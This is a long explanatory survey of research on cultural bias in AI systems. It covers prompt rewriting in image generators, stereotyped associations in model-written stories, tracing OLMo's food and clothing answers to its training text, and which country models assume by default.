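Image generators can make similar assumptions before they draw anything. Several commercial systems first pass the user's request to a language model, which rewrites it and usually adds detail. Users typically cannot turn this step off, and the websites do not show them the new wording.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the prompts as rewritten by OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room". They gave each system every prompt once in English with no country named, and again in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

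The team first measured how much naming a place changed the meaning of the rewritten prompt compared with the version with no place, where 0 means no difference. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, whose prompts were in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African places were close behind. Translation may account for some of this because the version with no place was always in English. But the United States scored lower than the United Kingdom, Australia and India, whose prompts were in English too.

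A different wording isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should look different from one in Chicago. The second measure therefore checks whether the same few details appear whatever the subject:

flattening = (share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place + share of prompts containing at least one of its ten most distinctive words) ÷ 2.

Suppose 20% of the vocabulary added for Switzerland is distinctive, and 90% of the Swiss prompts contain one of the ten words. The score is the average of the two, (0.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.55. In the study, Switzerland scored above 0.48 in each of its three languages, and Finland scored 0.55 with prompts in Swedish. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in nearly every prompt about these places, even when the subject was politics or advertising. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest.

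Nordic countries were among the least marked in *CULTURE-GEN*, so even rich Western countries can be caricatured. A picture also needs visible details, which may make the rewriting model more likely to describe scenery.

The most distinctive words for other places were just as predictable. For Egypt they included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "hieroglyph", for Mexico "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus", and for Saudi Arabia "desert" and "palm". GPT-3's sentences about jeans and T-shirts in China failed because they could describe anywhere. These words, by contrast, would make the country very easy to guess, but they give a poor idea of how most people there live.

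To test whether the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to two open image models that have no rewriting step. Another model then described the pictures. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos and the outback distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones distinctive of the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and dhotis without being asked, while the marigolds and the Taj Mahal came from the rewritten prompts.

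This is good evidence of cause and effect because the image model was the same in each comparison. But it covers only four countries and one system's rewriting, plus a smaller check on Switzerland. The team decided which words were stereotypical by reading the lists, without asking people from those countries.

### Patterns across 650,000 stories

A single picture of a chalet or story about a Jewish accountant is harmless. Such choices become a stereotype through repetition, so nobody can detect the stereotype by judging one sentence at a time.

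In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for repetition in about 650,000 stories that 23 recent models wrote in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as their religion, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to hospital. The model had to write a story of about 200 words that revealed the character's background. Three models, two of which had also written stories for the study, then recorded up to 19 attributes of each character, including income, education and origin.

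The team measured each association by its lift. For Jewish characters and finance, this is

lift = (share working in finance among characters whom the prompt made Jewish) ÷ (share working in finance among characters of all the religions tested).

If the shares were 24% and 10%, the lift would be 2.4. The team kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. It then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. By their ratings, 15% were harmful, and every model produced 20 to 45 of these. The table shows some that involve religion.

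| Fact in the prompt | What the stories tended to add | Models, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 |
| Jewish | Works in business, finance or law | 9 |
| Christian | Little education | 12 |
| Little education | Muslim | 1 |
| Little education | Hindu | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 linked Jewish characters to finance in both directions, although it scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard question-answering test for bias. The experiments on taboos also found that models could recognise a problem in a quiz but fail to avoid it in free writing.

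Many associations depended on the language. About half of a model's harmful ones appeared in at most two of the ten languages. The language also affected where characters came from. Among characters with an identifiable origin, 67% in the Spanish stories were Latin American and 9% European. In the Portuguese stories, 80% were Latin American and 3% European, so Portugal was nearly absent. In the English stories, 37% were Latin American, 33% North American and 4% European. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a study of some 350,000 AI-written children's stories in eight languages, also found that patterns in English often do not hold in other languages.

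Le Jeune and colleagues found more harmful associations about Christians in the seven languages where Christians are the majority than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. They had expected fewer harmful associations about a group in languages where it is the majority, which was true of Hindus in Hindi. They suggest that in those seven languages the word "Christian" tends to bring up a poorer part of the population. In the English stories, 46% of Christian characters were Latin American, 48% were immigrants and 78% had a low income.

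The income figure is less striking because several of the situations, such as applying for food stamps, require a poor character. Latin Americans were also common among English-language characters in general. The explanation is still plausible because the harmful associations with Christians were about education, literacy and origin, not belief.

The judgments of harm are the weakest part of the study. The raters all lived in the United Kingdom and about 90% were white, so they may have missed stereotypes familiar only in India or the Arab world. Only about eight people rated each association, and "people in cities are childless" came out as the fifth most harmful, which suggests that individual ratings are noisy. The counts of how often traits occur together do not depend on these raters.

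The team also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Forbidding stereotypical portrayals tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

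## Tracing answers about food and clothing back to training text

A model that answers "T-shirt" for people from almost everywhere, or "kimono" for a Korean, presumably learned this from its training text. Outsiders can rarely check, because most developers keep that text secret. OLMo-7B, a fairly small model released in 2024, is an exception because anyone can search Dolma, the collection of about three trillion words and word fragments it was trained on.

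In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma, OLMo-7B's training corpus, for the origins of the model's answers about food and clothing. They reused the prompts about an imaginary neighbour and the 110 countries and regions from *CULTURE-GEN*, an earlier study also led by Huihan Li. They collected 300 completions for each country and topic and had another model pick out the dishes and garments. Their method, MEMOED (short for "memorization from pretraining document"), tests whether the training text links each item to the country in the prompt.

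### Which documents count

A web page can contain both "Japan" and "miso soup" without connecting them. MEMOED therefore checks how close together the two stand, and how far the page is about Japan at all. For the second check it computes

signal-to-noise ratio = log₂ (mentions of the country ÷ mentions of all other countries),

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero. Nationalities such as "Japanese" count as mentions. The ratio is 0 when a page mentions the country as often as all others combined, and −1 when it mentions it half as often. The rules are:

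- At 0 or above, the page counts if the country and the item stand within 2,048 tokens (words or fragments) of each other, the longest stretch that OLMo-7B reads at once in training.
- Between −1 and 0, the page counts only if they stand within two sentences of each other.
- Below −1, the page does not count.

Suppose a page about soup mentions Japan 12 times, Korea three times and Italy once. Japan's ratio is log₂(12 ÷ 4), or about 1.6, so the page counts if "miso soup" is near enough. Korea's ratio is log₂(3 ÷ 13), or about −2.1, so the page does not count, even if it says that Koreans eat miso soup.

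These rules miss text by people who write about their own food without naming their country, such as a recipe that a cook in Osaka posts for the neighbours.

Web addresses can partly solve this problem. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used them to label web documents by region without reading the text, so a page can count for Japan without mentioning it. But they could assign a region to only 26% of the 30.9 billion documents. Even among the labels they trusted most, only 41% matched the region declared on the page itself.

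### A soup and a roast

MEMOED next computes, for every country for which OLMo-7B gave the item,

contribution score = (documents that count for the country) ÷ (all documents containing the item).

It then checks whether any country stands out from the rest:

z-score = (the country's score − the average score) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores).

If a country's z-score is at least 2.6, the item is "memorised" for that country.

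In an example with invented counts, a model has given miso soup and roast chicken as answers for ten countries each. Miso soup appears in 10,000 documents, of which 3,000 count for Japan, 200 each for Korea and China, and 50 for each of the other seven countries. Roast chicken appears in 200,000 documents, of which 4,000 count for the United States, 3,600 for the United Kingdom, 3,200 for France, 3,000 for Australia, and 2,000 for each of the other six.

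| | Miso soup | Roast chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Top country | Japan | United States |
| Its contribution score | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| Average score of the ten countries | 0.0375 | 0.0129 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0877 | 0.00375 |
| Top country's z-score | 2.99 | 1.89 |
| Memorised? | Yes, for Japan | No |

The United States has more documents about roast chicken than Japan has about miso soup. But several other countries have nearly as many about roast chicken as the United States, so the dish is not distinctive of any one country.

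The highest possible z-score depends on how many countries are compared, and with six or seven it is below 2.5, which is short of the 2.6 threshold. A dish that the model gave for six or seven countries can therefore never count as memorised, even if every relevant document is about just one of them. For five countries or fewer, the team used a much easier rule, under which the top country qualifies if its contribution score exceeds 1/110.

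Shared dishes are also at a disadvantage. If a dish is equally associated with three countries and not with any others, none of the three can reach 2.6 unless the model has given the dish for at least 24 countries. Couscous, which people eat across North Africa, could easily fall short.

The team repeated part of the analysis with a threshold of 2, which removes the problem with six or seven countries and reduces the one with shared dishes. The results hardly changed, so the choice of threshold probably matters more for particular dishes than for the overall pattern.

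### Four kinds of answer

Li and colleagues sorted the items into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The training text links the item to the country in the prompt. | Miso soup for Japan |
| Diffuse | The model gives the item for at least 55 of the 110 countries, with no particular link to any. | T-shirt, jeans, rice, meat |
| Borrowed from another culture | The item is memorised for one country, but the model gives it for another. | Kimono for Korea |
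| Weakly associated | The item is a vaguer version of a memorised one, or a variation on a diffuse one. | "Robe", from kimono; "blue shirt", from shirt |

A diffuse answer, such as a shirt for a Yemeni neighbour, is much the same as a generic statement.

The weakly associated items were the hardest to identify. The team asked an assistant version of OLMo to define each memorised item, and looked for answers that shared words with the definitions. If the assistant defines a kimono as a kind of robe, "robe" counts as derived from "kimono". The shared word makes a connection plausible, but the model could have learned "robe" from pages unrelated to Japan.

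Memorised items also aren't necessarily emblematic of a culture. The team asked 257 people born in eight of the countries, all now living in the United States, whether items were emblematic of their culture. Their judgments matched MEMOED's fairly well for clothing (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and less well for food (0.67). MEMOED counts the business suit as memorised for Japan, for example. Few people would call it emblematic of Japan, but it is closer than a kimono to what many people in Tokyo wear to work.

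### Many local dishes, seldom served

By this method, 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items were memorised, counting each item once however often the model produced it. The percentages are very different when every answer is counted.

| | Food: share of different items | Food: share of answers | Clothing: share of different items | Clothing: share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 46% | 4% | 26% | 0.8% |
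| Diffuse | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |
| Borrowed | – | 11% | – | 4% |
| Weakly associated | 39% | 5% | 65% | 3% |

Borrowed items have no separate share in the item columns because each is already a memorised item for some other country. 98 foods, such as chicken and rice, account for four fifths of what OLMo-7B wrote about dinner. The model produced more than a thousand dishes with a clear link to a country, but it produced most of them rarely. Quoting the 46% without the 4% makes the model's ordinary answers look much better informed than they are.

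The share of memorised answers varied greatly by country. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised, compared with nearly 30% for India and 11.5% for China. Thirteen countries had no memorised food answers, and 65 had no memorised clothing answers. Yemen was one of the 65, and 21% of its clothing answers were borrowed from elsewhere.

The United States is the most surprising case, because Dolma mentions it more than almost any other country, yet nearly 96% of its clothing answers were diffuse. Only 3% were memorised, though that is about four times the average for clothing. This may be partly because American clothes, like some English customs, have spread so widely. Jeans are American in origin, but a method that looks for items specific to one country cannot attribute them to the United States once the model lists them for every country.

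### What goes with frequency

The team used Spearman's correlation to compare these results with how often words and countries appear in Dolma. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| What they compared | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioning a country, and its number of memorised items | 0.67 | 0.54 |
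| How far a diffuse item outnumbers memorised ones in the text, and the number of countries for which the model gives it | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Documents on a country's food or clothing, and how often the model gives its items for other countries | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Documents on a country's food or clothing, and the share of its own answers that are borrowed | −0.52 | −0.10 |
| A country's number of memorised items, and its number of weakly associated ones | −0.03 | 0.17 |

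Language models tend to memorise more food and clothing items for countries with more training text, and to borrow items from these countries when answering about others. They borrow more for countries with less text, at least for food.

Because of how the method works, some of the first correlation would appear even if the model's behaviour had nothing to do with frequency. A country that appears in more documents will also appear near more dishes, which raises its contribution scores and therefore its number of memorised items. The third correlation has the same problem, since a country with more memorised items has more that can appear in answers about other countries. A fairer score would compare the number of documents linking a country and a dish with the number expected from how common each is.

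The second correlation does not depend on how often a country appears. For each diffuse item the team calculated

overshadowing ratio = average, over all memorised items, of (occurrences of the diffuse item ÷ occurrences of the memorised item).

The average ratio was over 1,000 for almost every diffuse garment, but very rare items inflate this average. If "shirt" occurs ten million times and three local garments occur a million, 100,000 and 100 times, the ratios are 10, 100 and 100,000, and the average is over 33,000. This doesn't affect the ranking of the diffuse items, because their counts are all divided by the counts of the same memorised items.

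### Why the common word wins

The overshadowing result suggests how generic answers arise. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, describes several causes. During training, common facts repeatedly shift the model's internal numbers in the same direction, while a rare fact shifts them only a few times, and other text can easily undo those changes. When the right word is an obscure name, a model can often reduce its average error more by predicting a common word instead.

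Items can also be lost when the model writes, because the software usually discards the least likely words before picking one, and these may include the name of a Yemeni garment. Li and colleagues varied the number of words kept and the amount of randomness, and over 90% of the items stayed the same. But every version still discarded some words, so the test does not show what the model would write if none were discarded.

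The team suggests that the model borrows an item from one country when answering about another because the two countries often appear together in its training text. They looked at documents that mention both countries and the item.

| Item | Memorised for | Often given for | Some themes of the shared documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimono | Japan | South Korea | Fashion, art, weddings |
| Hijab | Iran | Saudi Arabia | Women, rights, politics |
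| Biryani | India | Pakistan | Recipes, restaurants |
| Churrasco (grilled meat) | Brazil | Chile | Restaurants, wine |

Appearing in the same documents is a reasonable explanation for mix-ups between neighbouring countries. A model trained on many pages about "Asian fashion" learns that "kimono" is likely to appear soon after "Korean", though the Korean garment is the hanbok. But OLMo-7B also gave kimonos for Italy, Kenya and El Salvador. The team examined only four items and did not look at neighbours that appear in the same documents but borrow nothing from each other.

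An answer labelled "borrowed" can still be correct. Pakistanis do eat biryani, and many Saudi women wear the hijab. The hijab belongs to a religion, but MEMOED's groups are all countries and regions, so it had to be assigned to a place. MEMOED assigned it to Iran, perhaps because so many of the pages that mention the hijab are about Iranian politics.

Other collections of text are just as lopsided. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the places in cultural passages from CulturaX, a large multilingual web collection. In Spanish, 32% of the labelled passages were about Spain and 13% about Mexico. In Arabic, 19% were about Egypt, 11% about Saudi Arabia and 6% about Morocco. Such imbalances may partly explain why GPT-4.1 answered questions about Ecuador and Morocco better in English than in Spanish or Arabic. Cultural content was much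 scarcer in the post-training collections the team examined.

### More text, more variety?

*CULTURE-GEN* had already found a confusing link with frequency. Li and colleagues compared the number of different items a model gave for each country with the number of documents that mention the country along with words about the topic. They used Kendall's correlation, which has the same range as Spearman's but usually gives smaller values.

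| Topic | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −0.09 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Clothing | −0.17 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Exercise | −0.29 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Music | −0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Instruments | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Films and shows | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Front-door pictures | −0.24 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Front-door statues | −0.30 | 0.13 | −0.25 |

For Mistral, more documents mostly went with more varied answers, but for Llama 2 they went with less varied answers on every topic. The documents came from RedPajama, an open imitation of the data used for Llama models, so the counts may not match the training data of any of the three models. The team had also corrected Mistral's results, but not the others', for a tendency to favour certain countries, and suggested this may explain the difference. It recommended repeating the analysis with OLMo, whose training text is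 known.

The OLMo study suggests another explanation, that the variety of a model's answers is a poor measure of what it has learned. A newer version of OLMo-7B gave 107 different foods for Morocco and 99 for Bangladesh, but only 42 for France and 38 for Britain. For clothing it gave 97 items for Azerbaijan and 28 for the United States, though it is unlikely to have learned more about Azerbaijani clothes than American ones. A model that has learned little about a country may scatter its guesses, while one trained on the same few stock phrases thousands of times repeats them. MEMOED improves on counting items because it checks whether anything in the training text supports them.

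Frequent mentions can even make a name or dish harder for models to recognize. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out names, dishes and places from short passages. The models did best with Arab items that appear between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web collection. In Arabic, they did worse both with very rare items and with those that appear over a million times.

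Many of the very common Arabic names are also ordinary words. Makloube, for example, is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". Western names written in Arabic seldom have a second meaning like this. In Arabic passages, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones, while in English it identified at least 99% of both. Counting how often a word occurs can therefore exaggerate how much a model has read about the thing it names.

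### One small model, and no experiment on its text

MEMOED's results come from a single family of models. The team repeated two of the correlations with the newer OLMo-7B, trained on a revised version of Dolma. The correlation between a country's frequency and its number of memorised items was somewhat stronger, at 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing, but covered only ten countries. A larger model should remember more rare facts, so 79% is a poor estimate of the share of a current assistant's food answers that are diffuse.

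Answers from larger models can also be traced to training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a tool that matches phrases in an answer to training text to study the moral reasoning of OLMo-2-32B, which is more than four times the size of the model in the food and clothing study. Most of the matching text came from pretraining, though answers in languages other than English drew more on later stages. Nobody seems to have used this tool to repeat the food and clothing study.

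A more basic limit is that the team only observed the training text, without changing it. A famous country has more pages about it, but those pages may also be clearer, more repetitive or more often about food, and any of these might matter more than the number of pages. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with extra documents on Yemeni clothing, and see whether those documents make its answers about Yemen more specific. This is expensive because it requires repeating at least part of the training.

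*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) comes closer to such a test, though for facts in general. The researchers deleted every mention of certain subjects from a collection of Persian text before training a model further on it. The model could still recall some facts about those subjects in Persian, more often when the subject was common in its English text. Because of the deletion, it could not have learned these facts from the Persian collection. But the researchers did not control how often each subject appeared in English, so the subjects that the model recalled may have been easier for other reasons too.

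### Japan on the way to Korea

Training text can show what a model could have learned, but not what happens inside the model when it answers. A language model processes a question through a stack of layers, and each layer revises long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers can read or change these numbers in open models.

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to describe in words what the numbers at each layer of a language model represent. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a question about snacks at shopping malls in South Korea. The descriptions mentioned snacks in Japan at layers 10 to 14, Korea at layer 18, and the eventual answer, a filled pancake called hotteok, at layer 22.

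On a set of everyday questions, the right country first appeared at about layer 13 for China and the United States, but only at layer 22 for Algeria. Before that, the descriptions for Algeria often mentioned North Africa, France or Morocco. This resembles borrowing in OLMo-7B and suggests that the model may already be drawing on a neighbour's customs before it identifies the right country.

One weakness of the method is that the second model could add its own associations. With Llama, Japan was the most common wrong country for every country tested, including Spain and the United States. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the usual wrong country was the United States. Yu and colleagues checked that the descriptions of later layers matched the model's own explanations better than descriptions taken from science questions did, but they still call for further tests.

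Other researchers have looked for individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer, that are linked to culture. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate neurons that respond to a culture from those that respond to its language. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces which neurons contribute to an answer. It argues against finding them by how often they are active, because most words in a text about a culture are not themselves cultural.

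Changing a model's internal numbers gives stronger evidence than reading them. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) compared these numbers for questions with and without a cultural context, then added the average difference to them while the model answered new questions. This moved the answers towards the intended culture. An adjustment calculated from questions about people's names also worked for questions about cities, so the model seems to represent a country partly in a general way, not only as separate facts.

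### Blocking a false custom

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) used similar methods to find out why models switch from correct answers to wrong ones. Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries and are based on a website of cultural profiles. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is to open it later, but some prompts falsely state that people open gifts at once.

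When only the country was named, 58% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from Gemma 3 12B and 75% from Qwen 3.5 27B matched the documented custom. After a false statement, these shares fell to 18%, 16% and 43%.

The team then blocked Llama and Gemma from using the words of the false statement, but left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On customs that Llama had got right from the country's name, it answered correctly only 26% of the time after the false statement, but 89% of the time with the statement blocked. For Gemma, the figures were 18% and 86%. Both models therefore still had the knowledge when the false statement led them to answer wrongly. Blocking the statement helped much less on customs the models had got wrong to begin with.

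Most of the effect came from a few layers near the middle. Blocking the statement in four of Llama's 32 layers had 73% of the effect of blocking it in all of them. In Gemma, six of 48 layers accounted for 86%. Blocking a band of later layers, or a different part of the prompt, did not help. In all three models, true statements took effect at the same layers as false ones, so the models seem to do little to check a stated custom against what they learned in training.

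The wording of the prompt mattered more. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, all three models gave the right answer less than 8% of the time. When the user added a note of doubt, Qwen's accuracy rose to 91%. Assistants that look things up are particularly at risk, since a false claim on a web page comes with an apparent source.

The measurements also indicated that the models default to the United States when a prompt names no country. In all three models, adding "the United States" changed the internal numbers less than adding any other country. Country names that changed the numbers more also tended to improve the answers more. OLMo-7B's diffuse answers for Americans may have a similar cause, if the word "American" barely changes what the model writes.

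These experiments establish causes inside three open models, using English prompts and other models to judge the answers. They cannot show which training documents taught Llama about presents in Indonesia, and MEMOED cannot show why a model that has learned a custom fails to mention it. Further training helped with the second problem. After the team fine-tuned the models on examples that correct false customs, 85% to 93% of their answers did not follow a false statement, even for countries left out of the training. However, the fine-tuned models also followed true statements somewhat less often, and when the prompt named only the country, no version got more than 79% right.

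## Which country a model picks when the question names none

The measurements inside Llama, Gemma and Qwen suggested that the United States is the default country, the one a model falls back on when a prompt names none. A more direct test is to ask a question that names no country and see which one appears in the answer. Two studies from April 2026 did this with different kinds of question. Japan stood out in one and the United States in the other.

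### Any place will do

For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (2026), Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados compiled 1,320 open questions on 66 topics, from jewellery to labour law. A typical question is "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?", and the models were instructed to choose the place themselves. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the team removed any that hinted at a location. Eight models answered all 1,320 in 24 languages, giving about 253,000 answers. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

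GPT-4o-mini read each answer and listed up to five countries or regions the answer referred to. The team tried three prompts. One allowed only places named in the text, one allowed guesses, and one favoured named places but allowed cautious inference. The third worked best, matching human judgment on 98% of 264 answers. Those answers were in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so the check did not cover Hausa or Assamese.

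The team summarised the results with two measures. Diversity is the number of different places mentioned. Normalised entropy is how evenly the mentions are spread over those places:

normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) ÷ ln n,

where n is the number of places and each p is one place's share of the mentions. The result is 1 when all places get equal shares and approaches 0 when one place gets nearly everything. The table works this out for three invented models with 100 mentions each. Its last column, which the study does not use, converts the part above the division line into the number of equally common places that would be just as varied.

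| Mentions | Diversity | Normalised entropy | Equivalent number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 each for four countries | 4 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 70 for Japan, 10 each for three others | 4 | 0.68 | 2.6 |
| 79 for Japan, 3 each for seven others | 8 | 0.44 | 2.5 |

For the second model, the numerator is 0.94 and the denominator is ln 4, or 1.39, so the normalised entropy is 0.68. The third model's answers are about as varied overall as the second's, but its normalised entropy is much lower because it mentions more places, most of them rarely. This affects comparisons between models that differ in diversity.

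### Home first, then Japan

When a question named no country, models tended to pick one where the question's language is official. Such countries made up 43% to 78% of references, depending on the model. Among the remaining references, Japan was the most common country for five of the eight models and the United States for two, with a tie in the other model.

The table shows how much this varied by language. The percentages are shares of all answers in that language, and the last column is the average diversity of the eight models.

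| Language | Country where it is official | Japan | United States | No identifiable place | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27% | 19% | 2% | 157 |
| Russian | 36% | 13% | 6% | 2% | 146 |
| Chinese | 48% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 142 |
| Korean | 59% | 10% | 12% | 15% | 112 |
| Swahili | 78% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 89 |
| Hausa | 51% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 31% | 49 |
| Assamese | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1% | 41 |
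| Amharic | 77% | 0.4% | 1% | 11% | 38 |

Japan appears more often than the United States even in English. Over all 24 languages, with each language's home countries left out, Japan has 39% more mentions than the United States. That figure overstates Japan's lead, because English contributes nearly 2,900 mentions of Japan and none of the United States, which counts as a home country there. Without English and Japanese, the lead falls to 18%, and each country is ahead in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. Japan tends to lead in languages with a great deal of text online, such as Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German.

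The totals also combine very different topics. Twenty of the 66 cover beliefs, the arts, or food and leisure, where Japanese customs are especially well known abroad. The others include government, health and trade, so a different mix of questions could change which country comes first.

Models mentioned far fewer places in languages with little text online. The correlation between the diversity of places mentioned in a language and that language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was 0.84. The number of places is low partly because a model that answers most Assamese questions with India has few answers left for anywhere else. An Assamese speaker may want answers about India, but this focus is a limitation when they want to know how people live elsewhere. The amount of text is not the only factor, since models differed widely in the same language. In Bengali,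 Qwen mentioned 20 places and Llama mentioned 116.

Answers in a given language mentioned some of the countries where it is spoken more often than others. For example, 7,719 answers in Portuguese mentioned a Portuguese-speaking country, and 6,199 of those mentioned Brazil.

### Interesting or normal

Japan's lead seems to contradict earlier research that found a Western bias. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compared a model's answers to opinion survey questions with the answers of people in many countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

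The two findings can both be true. A request to describe a festival in any place is a request for an example, and a country with famous and distinctive festivals makes a good one. A model can pick Japan for the festival and still treat American life as the normal case when nobody has asked for an example. In markedness terms, Japan would be the favourite marked culture and the United States the unmarked one.

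*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) gave models statements that are true almost anywhere and asked which country each one described. The models answered "the United States" 6.8 times as often as "Kenya" and 2.7 times as often as the next most common answer.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) gave newer models a survey of cultural values without assigning them a nationality. On its scale, DeepSeek-V3.1's distance was 52 from the United States and 252 from Japan, while GPT-5's distances were 87 and 255. A later DeepSeek model was one of the eight that answered the open questions, so a model family can be much closer to American values than to Japanese ones and still belong to a group that repeatedly mentions Japan.

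Models show a similar preference in everyday choices. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four answers, each typical of a different, unnamed culture. Adjusted for how often each culture appeared, the models chose British answers 18% of the time, American ones 17%, and Ethiopian and northern Nigerian ones 3%. An even split among the 12 cultures would have given each about 8%. Japan was not among the 12, so the test cannot show where it would have ranked.

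Arora and colleagues then told the models where the user lived and that the user wanted a locally appropriate choice. The models picked the answer from the user's culture 50% to 66% of the time. This information helped most with cultures the models already favoured, so the gap between those and neglected cultures grew. For users in northern Nigeria, the models still picked another culture's answer 59% of the time.

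A model can mention a country often and still describe it inaccurately. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from three models with the World Values Survey. All three treated Japan as more group-minded than Japanese respondents' answers suggest. The paper attributes this to old stereotypes of Japan in the training text. A model that often uses Japan as an example could spread such a stereotype widely.

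No experiment has directly tested whether a model picks a country as an interesting example or as the norm. One way to test this would be to give the same model the same topics twice, asking once for an interesting place and once for an ordinary one.

### Emergency numbers and constitutions

The other study from April 2026, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" The team did not invite the models to choose a place. They wrote 44 questions and translated them into 12 languages, and annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country.

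A bare count of American answers would be misleading, because some are also right elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, according to the dataset. The team therefore computed, for every language except English,

US bias = (share of responses that include the American answer) − (share of correct local answers that match the American one).

On average, half of the responses included the American answer, and 26% would have done so by coincidence, so the bias was 24 percentage points. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

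In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. For example, a model answered a question in Korean about the international dialling code with the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 6.5%, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one, as when it answered a question in French about "the constitution" with the date of the US Constitution.

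Mor-Lan and colleagues also looked at how models choose among countries that share a language. They divided each country's share of the models' answers by its share of the correct answers, so a score above 1 means the models favour that country. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras and Bolivia. In French, they favoured France over Haiti and Mali. A country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher on average, but population explained less than half of the variation in scores.

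The US bias also varied by subject. It was 30 points for questions about the state but only 7 for "leisure and culture". This could help explain why Japan does so well in open questions about culture. But the leisure category has just three questions, on football, family size and the retirement age, so it doesn't measure the bias on food or festivals.

*Location Not Found*, like the open-question study, showed that the language of a question strongly affects which country a model assumes. Wang and Suresh (2026) show in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that instructions also matter. They gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services in English and Chinese. With no added instructions, about 24% of the English answers assumed American rules, and most of the others compared countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed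 American rules in 74.5% of English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese ones. Telling a model to give a single answer reveals its preference, but also makes it act on that preference more often than it otherwise would. The same caution applies to the open questions about culture, since people seldom tell an assistant to pick any country it likes.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also studied when in training the preference for certain countries appears. They compared eight open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba before and after post-training, using the 1,320 questions in English.

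A base model only continues text, so it needed a different prompt. The team showed it two general questions with answers, then two sample answers about culture that each began with "I'll choose" and a country's name, and finally the new question. The team discarded answers that merely repeated a country from the samples.

On average, post-training raised the number of answers mentioning Japan from 148 to 341, and those mentioning the United States from 299 to 343. Mentions of India fell from 146 to 92, and those of Russia from 26 to 3. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, but those of the United States fell in four, so the sharp turn the paper describes towards both countries is consistent only for Japan. Some of the rise also reflects models giving usable answers more often. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave no usable place for 783 questions, compared with 13 after post-training.

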